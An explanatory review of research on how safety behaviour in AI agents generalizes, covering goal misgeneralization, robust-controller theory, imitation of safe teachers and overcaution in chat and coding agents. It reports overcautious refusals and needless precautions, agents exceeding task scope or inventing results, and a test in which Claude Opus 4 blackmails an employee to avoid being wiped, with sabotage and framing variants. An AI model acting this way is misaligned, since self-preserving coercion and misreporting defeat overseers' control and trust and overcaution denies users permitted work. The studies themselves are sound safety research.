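*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the only reward came from a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, running competently to the end of the level and often missing the coin.

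More varied training reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the level. The training examples didn't have to cover every position, but they had to include coins away from the wall.

In these games, dodging enemies and obstacles transferred along with running and jumping. The agent had to dodge them to finish any training level, so avoiding hazards was part of the skill. This suggests caution may transfer well when the task depends on it, but coding tasks often don't depend on it. Deleting a user's photographs frees disk space just as well as deleting temporary files, so an agent can become very good at freeing disk space without learning to tell the two kinds of file apart.

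More recent work on medical control has the same limitation as the gridworlds. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight algorithms that learn to maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. The agents recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated patients with diabetes. Each agent trained on one patient and was then tested on nine others of the same age group and diabetes type.

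For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the safe range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients. One of the better algorithms dropped from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth had never learned to control glucose well, even in its training patient. But keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement, so the drop could equally be a loss of skill.

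### How sharply the right action changes

In May 2026, researchers proposed a mathematical reason why safety might transfer worse than skill. They treat a trained agent as a mapping from tasks to behaviour. If the right behaviour changes gradually as the task changes, an agent can handle a new task by doing roughly what worked on similar ones, but this works poorly if the right behaviour changes abruptly.

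The Lipschitz constant measures how abrupt the change can be. For a mapping K from tasks to behaviours, it is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of

(distance between K(task 1) and K(task 2)) / (distance between task 1 and task 2)

Suppose one user asks an agent to delete a folder called `build`, and another asks it to delete one called `builds`. An agent that ignores safety can run almost the same command for both. But if `build` contains files the computer can regenerate and `builds` contains the only copies of old releases, a safe agent should delete the first and ask about the second, even though the requests differ by only one letter.

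A steeper mapping can also require more training tasks. Suppose tasks lie along a line, and on each new task the agent copies its behaviour from the nearest training task. If the training tasks are a distance δ apart, the nearest one is at most δ/2 away, so the error is at most Lδ/2, where L is the mapping's Lipschitz constant. If L is ten times larger, the agent needs ten times as many training tasks for the same guarantee. If tasks vary in three independent ways, it needs about 10³ = 1,000 times as many. More practice on the same training tasks doesn't help, because the error comes from the gaps between them.

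### Ordinary and robust controllers

The researchers analysed this idea in linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. The state of a system, x, changes at each step according to

x_next = Ax + Bu + Dw

where u is the controller's action and w is an outside disturbance. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes both straying from the target and using effort. The matrix Q sets how much each kind of error matters, and it defines the task. The solution is a controller of the form u = K(Q)x.

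The "unsafe" controller minimizes the total cost without accounting for disturbances. The "safe" controller minimizes the worst possible ratio of total cost to the total squared size of the disturbances, a requirement called H∞ robustness. It therefore has to account for whichever disturbance would do the most damage.

A heater in one room gives a one-dimensional example. Let x be the temperature's deviation from the target, and suppose a tenth of it remains after one step if the heater does nothing. Set B and R to 1, and let q be how much the occupant minds the deviation. The table shows each controller's response to one degree of deviation, which is negative because the controller pushes the temperature back towards the target.

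| q | Ordinary controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0048 | −0.056 |
| 0.08 | −0.0075 | −0.089 |

The same change in q changes the robust controller more than 12 times as much as the ordinary one. The ordinary controller can mostly leave the room alone because deviations fade quickly whatever the occupant prefers. The robust controller has to prepare for a draught that blows the same way at every step, so its response depends much more on how much the occupant minds the cold.

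For systems with many dimensions, the researchers proved that, under certain conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

Here Lip is the Lipschitz constant and ‖·‖ is the norm of a matrix. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the direction in which deviations persist longest matches the direction in which actions are strongest and penalised least. The factor c has no upper limit, so the safe mapping can be any number of times steeper than the unsafe one.

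The factor c can also be less than 1, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee a steeper safe mapping. With α = 0.9, ‖B‖ = 0.5 and ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, c is 4.9 when ‖A‖ is 0.05 but only 0.81 when ‖A‖ is 0.3. In simulations, however, the researchers consistently estimated a steeper safe mapping, including in random systems that broke the theorem's conditions.

They then trained neural networks to predict the right controller for each task in a ten-dimensional system. With 64,000 training tasks, the network predicted the safe controllers more accurately than the unsafe ones on those tasks, but on new tasks its squared error was about 90 times larger for the safe controllers.

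### Copying safe and unsafe teachers

In three settings, the researchers also compared students that imitated a teacher that did the task safely with students that imitated one that ignored safety.

In the linear system, each student learned from examples of its teacher's actions in different states. In the second setting, the students flew a simulated quadcopter to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against gusts with a force of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight. Each student learned from flights to 30 targets and was then tested on 10 new ones.

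The third setting is the closest to a real agent. The student, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, had to create and update customer records through a web browser. Both teachers were GPT-5.2, but only the safe one had safety rules in its prompt. The rules required it to warn the user before saving personal data, before creating a contact with no phone number or email address, and before entering invalid values such as a deadline earlier than the start date. The student never saw the rules. It learned from 168 demonstrations, seven for each of 24 tasks, and the researchers tested it on six new tasks.

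| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Ordinary | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Linear system | Robust to disturbances | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for gusts | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | No safety rules | 15.77 | 16.93 |
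| Customer records | Safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

In the customer records setting, the error is the percentage of actions that differed from the teacher's. In the other two settings, it is a scaled squared error, so errors can be compared only within a setting.

The language model copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by just over 1 percentage point when it copied the unsafe teacher and by more than 9 points when it copied the safe one. A developer who tested only new records for familiar tasks would have missed nearly all of this difference. Each familiar task already came with several demonstrations, which suggests that adding more for those tasks might not help much.

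### Different from the teacher but perhaps just as safe

An imitation error isn't necessarily a safety failure. The language model's action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's character for character. If the teacher warned a user that an email address looked fake and the model gave the same warning in different words, the model's action was scored as wrong.

Differences in how the student worded its warnings could explain much of the gap. The safe teacher's demonstrations contained 2,673 actions, and the unsafe teacher's contained 2,349. The extra 324 actions make up about 12% of the safe total, and many are presumably warnings. If the student worded most of its warnings differently on new tasks, that alone could account for a gap of 9 points. The researchers had built automatic checks for whether an agent followed the safety rules, but they compared the students using exact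 matches instead.

The linear system has a similar problem. Several controllers can be equally robust, and the researchers picked one of them as the safe teacher, so a student could differ from its teacher without being less safe. In the quadcopter experiment, the error measures how far the student's rotor commands were from the teacher's, not how often the quadcopter would have entered a forbidden cube.

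The theorem also doesn't cover the severe actions that matter most for coding agents. It concerns disturbances in linear systems, where the danger comes from outside, but an agent that wipes a disk causes the harm itself. The quadcopter's forbidden cubes are a better analogy, but the theorem doesn't apply to them. A Lipschitz constant also describes the worst pair of tasks, so a mapping can be very steep in a few places and smooth almost everywhere else. Those steep places might not matter much for ordinary mistakes, but even a few unexpected failures are serious when each one can destroy data.

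The quadcopter also shows that safe behaviour can be complicated even when the rule behind it is simple. The forbidden cubes stay in the same place, but the path around them changes with the target. An agent that copies paths has to learn how the path changes. One that learned where the cubes are, for example by inferring the constraint from demonstrations, could plan a safe path to any target.

Kwon and colleagues recovered some of the lost safety in a related way, by adding a "shield" that checks actions before the agent takes them. The shield forecasts the patient's glucose after each likely action and makes dangerous actions less probable. It adjusts its forecasts to each patient using recent readings. In patients with type 2 diabetes who used insulin pumps, the shield increased the time in the safe range by about 14 percentage points for two of the algorithms. It helped other algorithms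 less, and in type 1 diabetes it slightly reduced the time in range for two of them.

A simpler shield with fixed glucose thresholds often made the results worse. It could respond to high glucose with too much insulin and then recommend food to correct the resulting low, which made glucose swing up and down. The safe range was the same for every patient, but a good shield also had to predict how each patient would respond. Similarly, the rule that a coding agent must not destroy the only copy of someone's work never changes, but the agent has to find out which files have copies.

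### Whether pretraining could make the mapping smoother

The steepness of a mapping depends on how we measure the distance between tasks. Suppose two requests are 0.1 apart when we compare their wording, while the right responses are 1 apart. The Lipschitz constant must then be at least 10. If the model represents the requests by whether the files are recoverable and who owns them, they might be 2 apart, and this pair would only require a constant of 0.5. The same representation could place dropping a database table close to deleting the only copy of a folder, although the commands look nothing alike.

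The researchers suggest looking for representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution. Pretraining might already provide some such representations, if models learn a general concept of harm from text. The gridworld agents had no such knowledge, so their failures may overstate the problem for language models.

The customer-records student was pretrained, and the gap still appeared. But the student was a very small model by current standards, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with larger ones, so the result can't show whether the gap shrinks as pretrained models improve.

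Changing the pretraining data might help too. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which was pretrained for safety, partly on unsafe documents rewritten as safe text with more context. Both were acceptably safe after the same safety training, but the model with safety pretraining kept its safety better through later fine-tuning. This is only indirect evidence, because keeping safe behaviour through further training is different from transferring it to new tasks.

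Safe behaviour did transfer to new tasks in Plaut's and Shen's experiments, which used larger models. Shen's agent had the rules in its instructions, whereas the customer-records student had to infer them from its teacher's actions. Stating a rule may therefore make safe behaviour easier to transfer, even if the right action still varies sharply from task to task.

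## The case that a few penalties make agents too cautious

Most of the evidence so far concerns agents that apply lessons about danger too narrowly, but agents can also show overgeneralized caution, applying those lessons to routine actions. On this view, an agent penalized for five deletions becomes careful, but it also hesitates to clear a build folder, rename a file or install a package.

### How an early penalty can last

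In reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from the actions it takes. If it overestimates an action, it takes the action again, gets a lower reward than expected and corrects the estimate. But it stops taking actions it underestimates, so those estimates stay wrong.

Suppose an agent earns +1 for deleting a disposable file, −10 for deleting any other file, and 0 for leaving a file alone. If 95% of files are disposable, deleting earns 0.45 on average, which is better than leaving files alone. The agent keeps a running average of its rewards for deleting and stops deleting once this falls below zero. One bad deletion among the first ten is enough to stop it, so about 40% of such agents (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would stop after a single penalty, without ever learning how the dangerous 5% of files differ from the rest.

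*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard agent that became too cautious in a gridworld where it had to cross an island without stepping into the water. Stepping in brought a penalty and ended the attempt. The agent explored at first, but soon gave low values to every cell, including the safe ones, and ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out.

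A second agent, which also received each cell's distance from the nearest water, learned to reach the goal. It gave low values to cells at the water's edge and high values to cells further inland. Mani and colleagues attribute the first agent's failure to "primacy bias", the lasting influence of early experience. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two agents differed in what they could observe, not in when they received penalties. But it shows that an agent is less likely to avoid safe places if it can tell them from dangerous ones.

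Agents rarely receive such distances, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps away the next failure was, using the agent's own past experience. In a driving simulator, adding these predictions raised one algorithm's success rate from 9% to 47% and cut its total collision cost from 2,715 to 1,997, though success varied widely between runs. Simply giving safety more weight in training reduced both failures and task performance. Agents can therefore become safer without becoming too cautious. However, these agents failed thousands of times in training, so the results show the effect of early penalties rather than of only a few.

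Language-model agents may be less prone to this problem because they have already learned in pretraining that temporary files are usually disposable. But GRPO could still cause it. If penalties make deletion so rare that an agent deletes nothing in any of its eight attempts at a task, there is no successful deletion to reinforce.

### Fear learned from 38 examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tested caution learned from a few examples. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated 3D world where entering a dangerous area ended the attempt but brought no penalty. They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences of approaching the danger and 38 of moving elsewhere. The network then penalized the agent whenever the similarity between its last few observations and an approach to danger exceeded a set threshold. A lower threshold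 makes the network penalize more situations.

| Fear threshold | Average steps survived (maximum 150) | Highest goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.057 |
| 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.082 |

Sanchez and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a low threshold keeps the agent alive and a high one lets it take risks and find the goal more often. The lowest and highest thresholds fit this description, but the agent with the middle threshold survived longest and had the lowest reward of the three. The average goal reward was 0.001 or less at every threshold, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that started from a known good policy. So 38 examples were enough to change how long the agent survived, but it was already so poor at reaching the goal that more caution could hardly make it worse.

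Penalizing an agent too broadly can also be dangerous. An older version, which compared single images instead of sequences, penalized the agent slightly at every step, wherever it was. Ending the attempt early became the best way to avoid further penalties, and the agent survived only 60.8 steps on average.

### Refusals triggered by words

Chat models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023), an early test of this, attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one version of Llama 2 replied that the question was not meaningful. Changing the system prompt helped, but not consistently.

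Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the problem to how the training answers are written. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones from the collection that Bianchi and colleagues had used. The safe answers in that collection usually open with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain what is wrong. Kim and Kim trained separate models on different parts of these answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered, using harmless questions from *XSTest* and harmful ones from another benchmark:

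| Safe answers in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Removing the stock refusal made both models much more useful but also led them to answer a few more harmful requests. The number of safety examples was the same in every row.

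The refusal's consistent wording seems to matter more than its meaning. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal at the start of every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama still answered only 44% of the harmless questions. Varying the refusal's wording raised the share it answered from 39% to 55%.

They also tested how closely refusals are tied to single words by adding the stock refusal only to answers about requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share stayed the same for questions about drugs, killing and stealing. But for harmless questions about money, it fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four words they chose.

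About 50 examples can therefore make a model overcautious about a word. In such cases, the model's reliance on a surface feature causes both the excessive caution and the shallow learning.

### When refusing is the easiest way to be safe

The reward can also encourage refusal. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a document collection. The training set had about 79,000 ordinary questions and 12,000 harmful ones. On the harmful questions, an unsafe answer scored −1.5, while a safe answer scored from 1 for a flat refusal to 4 for a full and useful reply. The model also gained reward for each safe search and lost reward for each unsafe one.

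For comparison, Zhan and colleagues trained another version that gave every safe answer the same score of 4, so a flat refusal earned as much as real help. They then tested the models on 300 harmless prompts that sound harmful:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers on a set of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 1.0% | 32.4% |
| Safety, with a reward for helpfulness | 12.1% | 2.2% |
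| Safety, without a reward for helpfulness | 27.3% | 2.6% |

Dropping the helpfulness reward more than doubled refusals without making the model safer. Refusal is a simple response that works for every harmful request, so training is unlikely to teach a model anything subtler unless better answers earn a higher reward. Even with the helpfulness reward, safety training increased refusals from 1.0% to 12.1%. Some of these refusals are debatable, such as one in which the model declined to suggest chemicals for imitating a dangerous reaction in a video but offered safer alternatives.

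### Caution in agents that use tools

Dai and Wang (2027), in *AGENTGUARD*, turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules and added the relevant ones to an agent's instructions. Each rule covers when it applies, what to avoid, when the action is still allowed and what to do instead. They didn't train the model, so the results show how much an agent overapplies lessons from past failures when it reads them as text.

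Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 100 new tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Each task combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The rules cut the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as exceeding the task's scope or inventing a result, from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But with the rules, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without them.

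Reviewers credited the rules with preventing an abnormal action in 129 of the 300 runs, and in 100 of those the agent lost no legitimate work. Most of the benefit therefore didn't come from blanket refusal. Still, 55 runs lost some legitimate work, while only seven became less safe, so the rules erred mainly towards caution. This happened even though the rules spelled out exceptions and alternatives. (The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.)

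A cautious agent isn't necessarily a safe one, however. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, put 13 models through simulated jobs averaging 14.7 turns and counted both unsafe actions and refusals of permitted work. Five of the models illustrate the range:

| Model | Unsafe completions | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% |
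| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

Models that take more unsafe actions also tend to refuse more permitted ones, with a correlation of about 0.94 between the two error rates across the 13 models. This is the opposite of what would happen if the models differed only in how cautious they were. The weaker models seem to have trouble telling permitted actions from prohibited ones, so they make both kinds of mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to being overcautious, with few unsafe actions but more refusals than several less safe models.

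This comparison doesn't show how extra penalties would affect any one model. The *SafeSearch* results suggest that a developer could make a given agent both safer and more timid. The percentages are also approximate, since Llama supposedly completed 98% of the harmless versions of the dangerous jobs while over-refusing 9% of them.

### Unnecessary defensive work

Coding agents also show a milder kind of caution, often called over-defence, in which they finish the job but take unnecessary precautions. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 200 pairs of programming tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one fact that determines whether a precaution is needed. For example, an agent doesn't need to back up a file if the project can regenerate it.

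Even when that fact was available, the rate of unnecessary precautions across eight models ranged from 11.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Models that completed more tasks didn't take fewer unnecessary precautions. Of the overcautious runs, 92.7% still passed the tests, so a developer who checks only whether the code works would miss most of them.

Some facts reduced excessive precautions much more than others. Stating how much checking was wanted cut the rate of excessive precautions from 78.5% to 26.4%. But stating that the risk was already being handled elsewhere, such as by an automated system that runs the tests, lowered the rate only from 21.8% to 20.9%.

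Over-defence makes agents less useful to users. Twenty experienced developers rated finished runs without knowing which model had produced them. Runs with unnecessary precautions averaged 2.58 out of 5, and the developers would have accepted 38% of them unchanged. The other runs averaged 3.85, and the developers would have accepted 78% of those unchanged.

### Whether safety penalties cause over-defence

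The two main studies of over-defence don't show that training penalties cause it. Neither tested safety penalties, and the second suggests that the problem persists for lack of any training signal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did link caution to training in 2025, when he wrote that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that a program raises when something goes wrong.

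In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when an agent first does more than the task needs. Typically, the required test has just passed, and the agent can either submit its work or run the test again. They call this a silent fork because both choices lead to success. In 316 of the 317 forks they found in a 4-billion-parameter model's successful runs, neither choice changed the code.

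A reward for finishing the task can't teach the agent which way to go. At a given point in a run, the policy gradient is the sum over actions of

(slope of the action's probability) × (expected reward after that action)

At a silent fork, the expected reward is the same for every action, so we can take it outside the sum. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to zero, and the whole expression is zero.

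This explains why outcome training doesn't remove over-defence, but not where the habit comes from, since a zero signal can't create a habit either. The habit could plausibly come from training on other tasks, where an extra check catches a real bug and earns a reward, and then spread to silent forks. The *ParanoiaEval* paper offers a similar explanation, that agents extend thorough checking beyond the point where it is useful. Safety penalties could contribute in the same way, but nobody has compared agents trained with and without them.

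Penalizing over-defence directly doesn't necessarily help. Luo and colleagues trained the same small model with GRPO, rewarding only runs that succeeded with no unnecessary checks at all. If a share ρ of attempts earns the reward, the chance that a group of G attempts contains any difference for GRPO to learn from is

1 − (1 − ρ)^G − ρ^G

If the agent makes the right choice half the time at each fork, its success rate ρ on a task with one fork is 0.5, and a group of eight attempts almost always contains different rewards. With six forks, ρ falls to 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, and only 12% of groups contain different rewards. In the experiment, 71% of groups had identical rewards on tasks that didn't state how much checking was needed, and over-defence was no lower after 12 rounds.

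DPO training reduced excessive checking more when it targeted the points where the agent had taken an unnecessary action. Each training pair contrasted that action with a suitable one at the same point. On new projects, this training lowered the rate of excessive checking from 70.3% to 58.9% and the median run time from 143 to 90 seconds. Training on similar pairs at random points in the runs lowered the rate only to 67.7%.

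### Adding the safe counterparts

The usual reply to the worry about overcaution is that developers can prevent it by adding safe examples that resemble the dangerous ones, in which the agent should go ahead. An agent penalized for deleting photographs and rewarded for deleting build folders can't do well on both kinds of example by avoiding every deletion.

The best evidence here comes from an early round of the silent-forks experiment, though in that case the model became less cautious, not more. Luo and colleagues first trained the model on 55 pairs that discouraged unnecessary checks. The model overgeneralized and began to skip checks that the task required. It completed 70% of tasks like those in training, instead of 99%. They then added 44 pairs in which the right action was to run the required check. Completion returned to 99%, and the model no longer submitted work without checking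 it.

So a few dozen one-sided examples were enough to make an agent go too far, and a similar number of counterparts corrected it. The same remedy may well work for excessive caution, but the tests in this experiment took only a little time, and Luo and colleagues explicitly left out cases where the right amount of care depends on how bad a failure would be. The correction also increased unnecessary checking on one of two sets of new tasks, where the share of runs with too many checks rose from 4.5% to 5.9%. On the other set, it stayed at 2.5%.

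An agent that has learned to avoid `rm -rf` would need examples of harmless uses of that command, because examples of harmless database work wouldn't correct the avoidance.

### How many false alarms a prevented disaster is worth

Some false alarms are worth accepting. Let p be the probability that an action is severe, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of holding back from a safe action. Holding back is worthwhile when

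pL > (1 − p)c

If a severe deletion would destroy 1,000 hours of work and a false alarm wastes ten minutes, the agent should hold back whenever the risk exceeds about 1 in 6,000. So an agent could be right to ask about many deletions that turn out to be harmless.

Dai and Wang's results allow a rough calculation for a whole set of rules. Per 1,000 runs, the rules prevented 423 abnormal ones and caused 193 over-refusals. But every test task contained a planted problem, which is far from normal use. Suppose that the over-refusal rate stays the same on ordinary tasks, that the benefit appears only in tasks with a problem, and that each over-refusal costs ten minutes:

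| Tasks that contain a problem | Over-refusals per abnormal run prevented | Loss per abnormal run at which the rules break even |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 46 | 7.6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 456 | 76 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45,600 | 7,600 hours |

The rules are clearly worthwhile in the test. But when problems arise in only one task in 100,000, the rules are worthwhile only if each failure they prevent would have wasted several working years. That threshold is probably too high, because some over-refusals were reactions to the planted problem and wouldn't occur in an ordinary task. However, the calculation doesn't account for people approving actions without checking them, which too many alarms encourage.

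The time lost to each false alarm matters as much as the number of false alarms. If the agent spends ten seconds looking for a backup instead of refusing and delaying the user by ten minutes, the break-even loss with one problem per 1,000 tasks falls from 76 hours to 76 minutes. A developer can therefore accept an agent that is often suspicious, as long as it usually resolves its suspicions by checking and interrupts the user only when the check fails.

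## The case that reasons matter more than the number of examples

Five penalized deletions fit at least four different rules. More deletions of the same kind wouldn't rule any of them out, but an explanation could. If the agent in a demonstration writes that it is keeping the photographs because nobody has another copy, the lesson is clearly about lost data and not about `rm -rf`. On this view, developers gain more from giving good reasons, either in the examples or in text the model reads beforehand, than from collecting more examples. They would also do better to use demonstrations and written explanations than penalties, because a penalty is only a number and can't include a reason.

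Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares how often the same model chose to do serious harm after training on each of several datasets.

### Three tests with a harmful shortcut

Their tests put the model in a fictional organization, where it works as an agent with a goal and discovers a harmful way to achieve it. In the blackmail test, the model reads emails showing that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. In the other two tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the percentage of runs in which the model takes the harmful option.

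Older models did this often. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, or on their base models. Anthropic pretrained both before it published the blackmail test, so neither could have learned about it in pretraining.

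They blame a gap in the safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. One piece of evidence for this is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the research-sabotage test had a name other than Claude.

### Ten thousand refusals

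Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations similar to the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, collected responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the harmful option. Training Sonnet 4 on these transcripts only lowered its average misalignment rate across the three tests from 22% to 15%.

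They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt and deleted that instruction before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty and leaves final decisions to humans. The new responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones sometimes ignored the harmful option. Training on the new responses reduced misalignment to about 3%. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

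In the last dataset, the assistant advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant itself faces no temptation.

| Data added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, harmful responses removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, responses that discuss ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
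| The same, in a larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset matched the largest set of test-like cases with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also changed how the model reasoned in the blackmail test. In a typical run before training on the advice, the model acknowledged that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because it put its goal first. After training, it listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles, and accepted being replaced as a legitimate company decision.

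### How the advice dataset was built

The dataset is based on Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Claude itself did most of the work:

1. It divided the constitution into smaller sections.
2. For each section, it invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. It drafted the prompt, including the user's message.
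4. It reviewed the draft and rewrote it to sound more like a real user.
5. It answered, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A new copy of Claude read the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The last step mattered most. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full process. Leaving out the fourth step raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

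In a sample conversation that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. An earlier automated response had cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a number and suggests that the system take easily reversible measures immediately but get human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. The conversation doesn't involve files, but a coding agent needs much the same principle before it deletes a folder.

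However, the advice is closer to the tests than it looks. To generate the scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles. The content of the examples was therefore aimed at the failure, even though their format was new. A developer worried about data loss would similarly have to choose principles about data loss, and might miss a hazard nobody had thought of.

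Sonnet 4 also wrote the answers it was later trained on. It could already give good advice when given the constitution, and training made it reason that way without the text. This drew out an existing ability more than it taught a new one, which may be why so little data was enough.

### Results on separate audits

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether a low score on three tests meant the model behaved better elsewhere. They used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misalignment on that assessment, even though it had worked on the three tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

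This makes it risky to train an agent on scenarios that resemble the test, because the training can stop the bad behavior that the test detects without fixing the rest of the problem. A developer who trains an agent on staged deletions and then tests it on more staged deletions could wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

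### Unused tool definitions

Another improvement came from changes to the training exercises that had nothing to do with reasons. In reinforcement learning, Anthropic's safety exercises mostly consisted of a harmful request in a plain chat. Kutasov and colleagues made new versions that kept the user's message but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful, and a human was always in the conversation.

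Mixing these versions with the originals made the model improve faster on the three agent tests, by a small but statistically significant amount. This fits with what Pan and colleagues found, that tool descriptions in JSON weaken a model's tendency to refuse. If a model has only been trained to refuse in chats without tools, examples of refusal with tools present may break the link between tool descriptions and compliance. But Kutasov and colleagues changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the tools may account for only part of the effect.

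Varying the surroundings is easy for a developer with few severe examples, since it needs no new disasters. It also helped without any added explanation, which is evidence against a strict version of the view that reasons are what matter.

### How earlier reading changes what examples teach

Training can also supply reasons before examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains a model on synthetic documents about its "spec", a written description of how it should behave.

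In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec attributed the preferences to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other to a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

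The copies learned different values. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that read the documents but never saw the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the examples contributed too.

The five deletions are ambiguous in the same way as the cheese preferences, and Bayes' rule shows what earlier reading could change. Suppose an agent could be careless, could avoid only the command `rm -rf`, or could avoid all irreversible loss. Each demonstration of leaving files alone is three times as likely to come from either careful type as from the careless one. The documents contain no demonstrations, but they make concern about lost data a more likely reason for caution. With made-up starting probabilities, the results are:

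| Training | Careless | Avoids only the command | Avoids irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Five demonstrations | 4% | 87% | 10% |
| Documents | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Documents, then five demonstrations | 4% | 10% | 87% |

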